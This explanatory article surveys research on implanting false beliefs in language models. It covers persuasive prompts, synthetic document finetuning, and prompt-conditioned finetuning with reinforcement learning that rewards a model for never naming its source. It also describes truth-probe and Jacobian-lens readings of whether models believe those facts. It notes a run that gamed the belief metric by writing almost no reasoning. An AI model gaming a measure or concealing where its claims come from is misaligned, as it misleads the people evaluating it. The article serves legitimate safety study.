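In the false account of the Kansas vote, an amendment called "Value the Unborn" passes by 52% to 48%. When told to answer according to what it actually believed, the prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment and gave its real name, "Value Them Both". In another test, a user attributed the model's false answer to a different model and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model again corrected the result and added that 59% had voted against. Neither the real name nor the 59% was in the false account, so the model must have retrieved them from its weights even with the false account in its context.

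The model didn't always recover the truth. In a four-turn debate with another model, it eventually conceded that its story was "problematic" but never stated the real result.

These tests also have a weakness, because the challenges are themselves claims in the context. A model that follows whatever it read last would drop the false fact when told that something was false, whatever it represented before. Slocum and colleagues found signs of this. A search result with the true account made even document-trained models give up much of their false belief, and one with the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which had the correct fact in its weights.

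Like the persuasive prompts, the instruction to pretend led the model to answer direct questions falsely, but much less often when it was also asked for scrutiny. The model may therefore have been playing along. The online essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that no current measure can distinguish a model that believes something from one role-playing the belief. It suggests that harmful beliefs might make a slightly better test, though not an entirely reliable one, because a model may refuse to pretend when the consequences are bad. Slocum and colleagues ran a related test and found that when a wrong answer would cause harm, models told to pretend gave the false fact less often than document-trained models did, at least for subtle facts and recent events.

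### Training on synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues compare prompting with a training method called *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF). A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat the false fact as established, and the target model then trains on them. The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. If SDF works, the model stores the falsehood as a fact, so a prompt asserting it would no longer contradict the model's stored knowledge.

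SDF facts usually survived the scrutiny, the debates and longer reasoning. In Qwen3 32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking made almost no difference, and the model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The egregious facts were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

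Even a warning that the documents were false did little to weaken their effect, except on the egregious facts. But when Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, and then removed that prompt, the model did not adopt the false facts. The researchers suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary answers alone. If so, a model can learn to act on a falsehood without replacing the stored fact.

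Training can also affect more than the intended fact. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes on small Llama models before and after SDF. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe readings changed for related statements, as intended, but also for control statements, where they should have stayed the same. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the readings for control statements mostly stayed the same, but those for related statements did not always change.

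### Training a model to accept whatever the prompt states

SDF needs a new training run for every false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would accept any fact placed between two "facts" tags in its system prompt. They call the method *prompt-conditioned SDF*. Each training example is a fact in the tags followed by a document that takes the fact for granted, and the model learns to predict the document. They trained their main version of Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 facts. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat the tags as a sign of falsehood.

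The *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the tags or the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. The table shows this rate for simple questions about facts that were not in the training data.

| Facts in training | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the rate rose by about 0.1 for every tenfold increase. The low starting point is partly due to the strict definition. In a separate test, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but in only 8% without citing the prompt. The gap was wider in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which after training acted on about 90% of the facts but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases. It had learned to follow the tags, but usually treated their contents as something it had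 been told.

To make the model cite the source less often, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. A response earned a reward only if it acted on the fact and never named the source. They caution that this directly trains the model to score well on their own measure, so a higher belief rate may only show that the model has learned not to mention the tags. In one failed run, for example, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning.

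The gap was wider when a user pushed back, first asking the model whether the fact was accurate and then twice telling it that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model asserted the false fact throughout in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the version with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models with SDF training on that fact held on to it more often than any of these.

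### How the Jacobian lens works

Because the model's behaviour could not settle the question, Sutradhar and Roger also read its activations with the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns a middle layer's vector into a list of words, but it first estimates what that vector would do to the rest of the network:

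1. Run ordinary text through the model. At one layer, calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual-stream vector would change the last layer's vector, at the same position and at every later one. The grid of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the matrices over many positions and texts. This removes effects peculiar to one text.
3. To read a new vector, multiply it by the average matrix.
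4. Apply the model's final normalization and output matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

In symbols, for layer ℓ and positions t and t′, with t′ at or after t:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the output matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Without J_ℓ, the second formula is the logit lens.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can differ. Suppose the first number in the final vector raises the probability of "Sydney" and the second raises the probability of "false". At layer 20 the vector is (1, 0), which the logit lens decodes as "Sydney". But if adding 0.1 to the first number at layer 20 changes the final vector by (0.02, 0.08) on average, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.8) and decodes it as "false".

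The lens lists the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later, so it can miss information that the model uses but is not about to put into words. In one test by Gurnee and colleagues, a Claude model correctly continued a passage written in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage.

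### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger made a list of 15 English words, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese words, which they included because Qwen's activations often decode into Chinese. At each position and layer, they counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were on the list. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36, measured at the closing tag and the few tokens after it, before the user's message begins.

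| Model | Fact in the tags | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

A count of 0.534 means about one falsity word in every two lists of ten. True facts produced almost none, so the original model evidently represents the fact as false while reading the system prompt, before it receives a question. After prompt-conditioned SDF, false and true facts look nearly the same. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the original lens had not simply stopped working.

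Sutradhar and Roger take this as a sign that the trained model isn't treating the fact as false internally. But their training could have lowered the count more directly. The documents that follow the tags never dispute the fact, because an editing step removed all hedging and any allusion to the truth. The model had hundreds of thousands of chances to learn that words like "wrong" don't follow the tags. Since the lens detects words the model is likely to output, the count could fall even if some other part of the vector still marked the fact as false.

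Training reduced the signs of disbelief for system prompts in general, although the models had learned to accept only tagged facts. When the researchers put simple false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data into the system prompt without the tags, the original model's count was 1.74, and the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. Inside the tags, the same statements scored 1.46 in the original model and at most 0.01 in the trained ones, so the tags removed nearly all the signs of disbelief that remained after training.

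The word list may also fail to detect pretence. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" appeared in the lens when a Claude model played another character, but the list's 15 English words include neither "fictional" nor "pretend". A model that treated the tagged fact as part of a game could therefore score close to zero.

The count also did not consistently predict how well a particular fact would survive push-back. Facts with higher counts were less likely to survive in the model trained with reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of −0.37), but there was no such relation in the model trained without it (+0.03).

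### Why the two instruments disagree

When an ordinary model has a false fact in its system prompt, the truth probe reads the fact as true, but the Jacobian lens reads it as false. The experiments also differ in ways other than the instrument used.

| | Standard truth probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B |
| False fact in the prompt | The most effective of 20 persuasive prompts | Usually one sentence |
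| Position of the reading | The answer letter | The end of the system prompt, or the words of an answer |
| Layers | 35 of 80 | 16–28 of 36 |
| What it detects | Whether an answer resembles correct answers | Whether words like "wrong" are close to being said |

The layers are probably not the main cause, since both readings come from the middle of the network or a little later.

The models' behaviour is a more likely explanation. Llama usually went along with its persuasive prompt, while the original Qwen model acted on tagged facts in only 30% of responses. Signs of disbelief are unsurprising in a model that goes on to reject the claim. A fairer comparison would use only the cases in which Qwen accepted the false fact.

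Sutradhar and Roger also took readings over whole answers, and the original model again showed many falsity words. But it would not assert the false facts itself, so they fed it answers written by the trained model. Those readings show how Qwen responds to false statements it didn't write, but they can't show what happens when it adopts a false fact on its own.

The position also matters. At the end of the system prompt, the model has processed only the claim. By the answer letter, it has also processed a question and two options, and may have computed which option the prompt calls for. A model could represent the claim as false at the first position and still represent the false option as the appropriate answer at the second. Both can occur in a single run because later text cannot change earlier vectors.

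They could even coexist in a single vector, which might resemble those of correct answers and still make "wrong" more likely than usual.

The choice of facts may also explain some of the disagreement. The probe did not classify the most egregious falsehoods as true, and the lens's 0.534 is an average over facts of every kind. The simple falsehoods from Marks and Tegmark produced counts about three times as high, which suggests that the falsity words come mainly from claims the model can easily classify as false. The probe and the lens might agree on those claims.

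Neither study used both methods on the same model and prompt, so we don't know whether Llama internally represented the false facts as false before answering in line with them, or whether a persuasive prompt prevents that signal from forming or only outweighs it later. For Qwen, no truth probe was run on the trained model, so the near-zero counts could mean that the model no longer represents tagged facts as false, or only that it no longer tends to say so.
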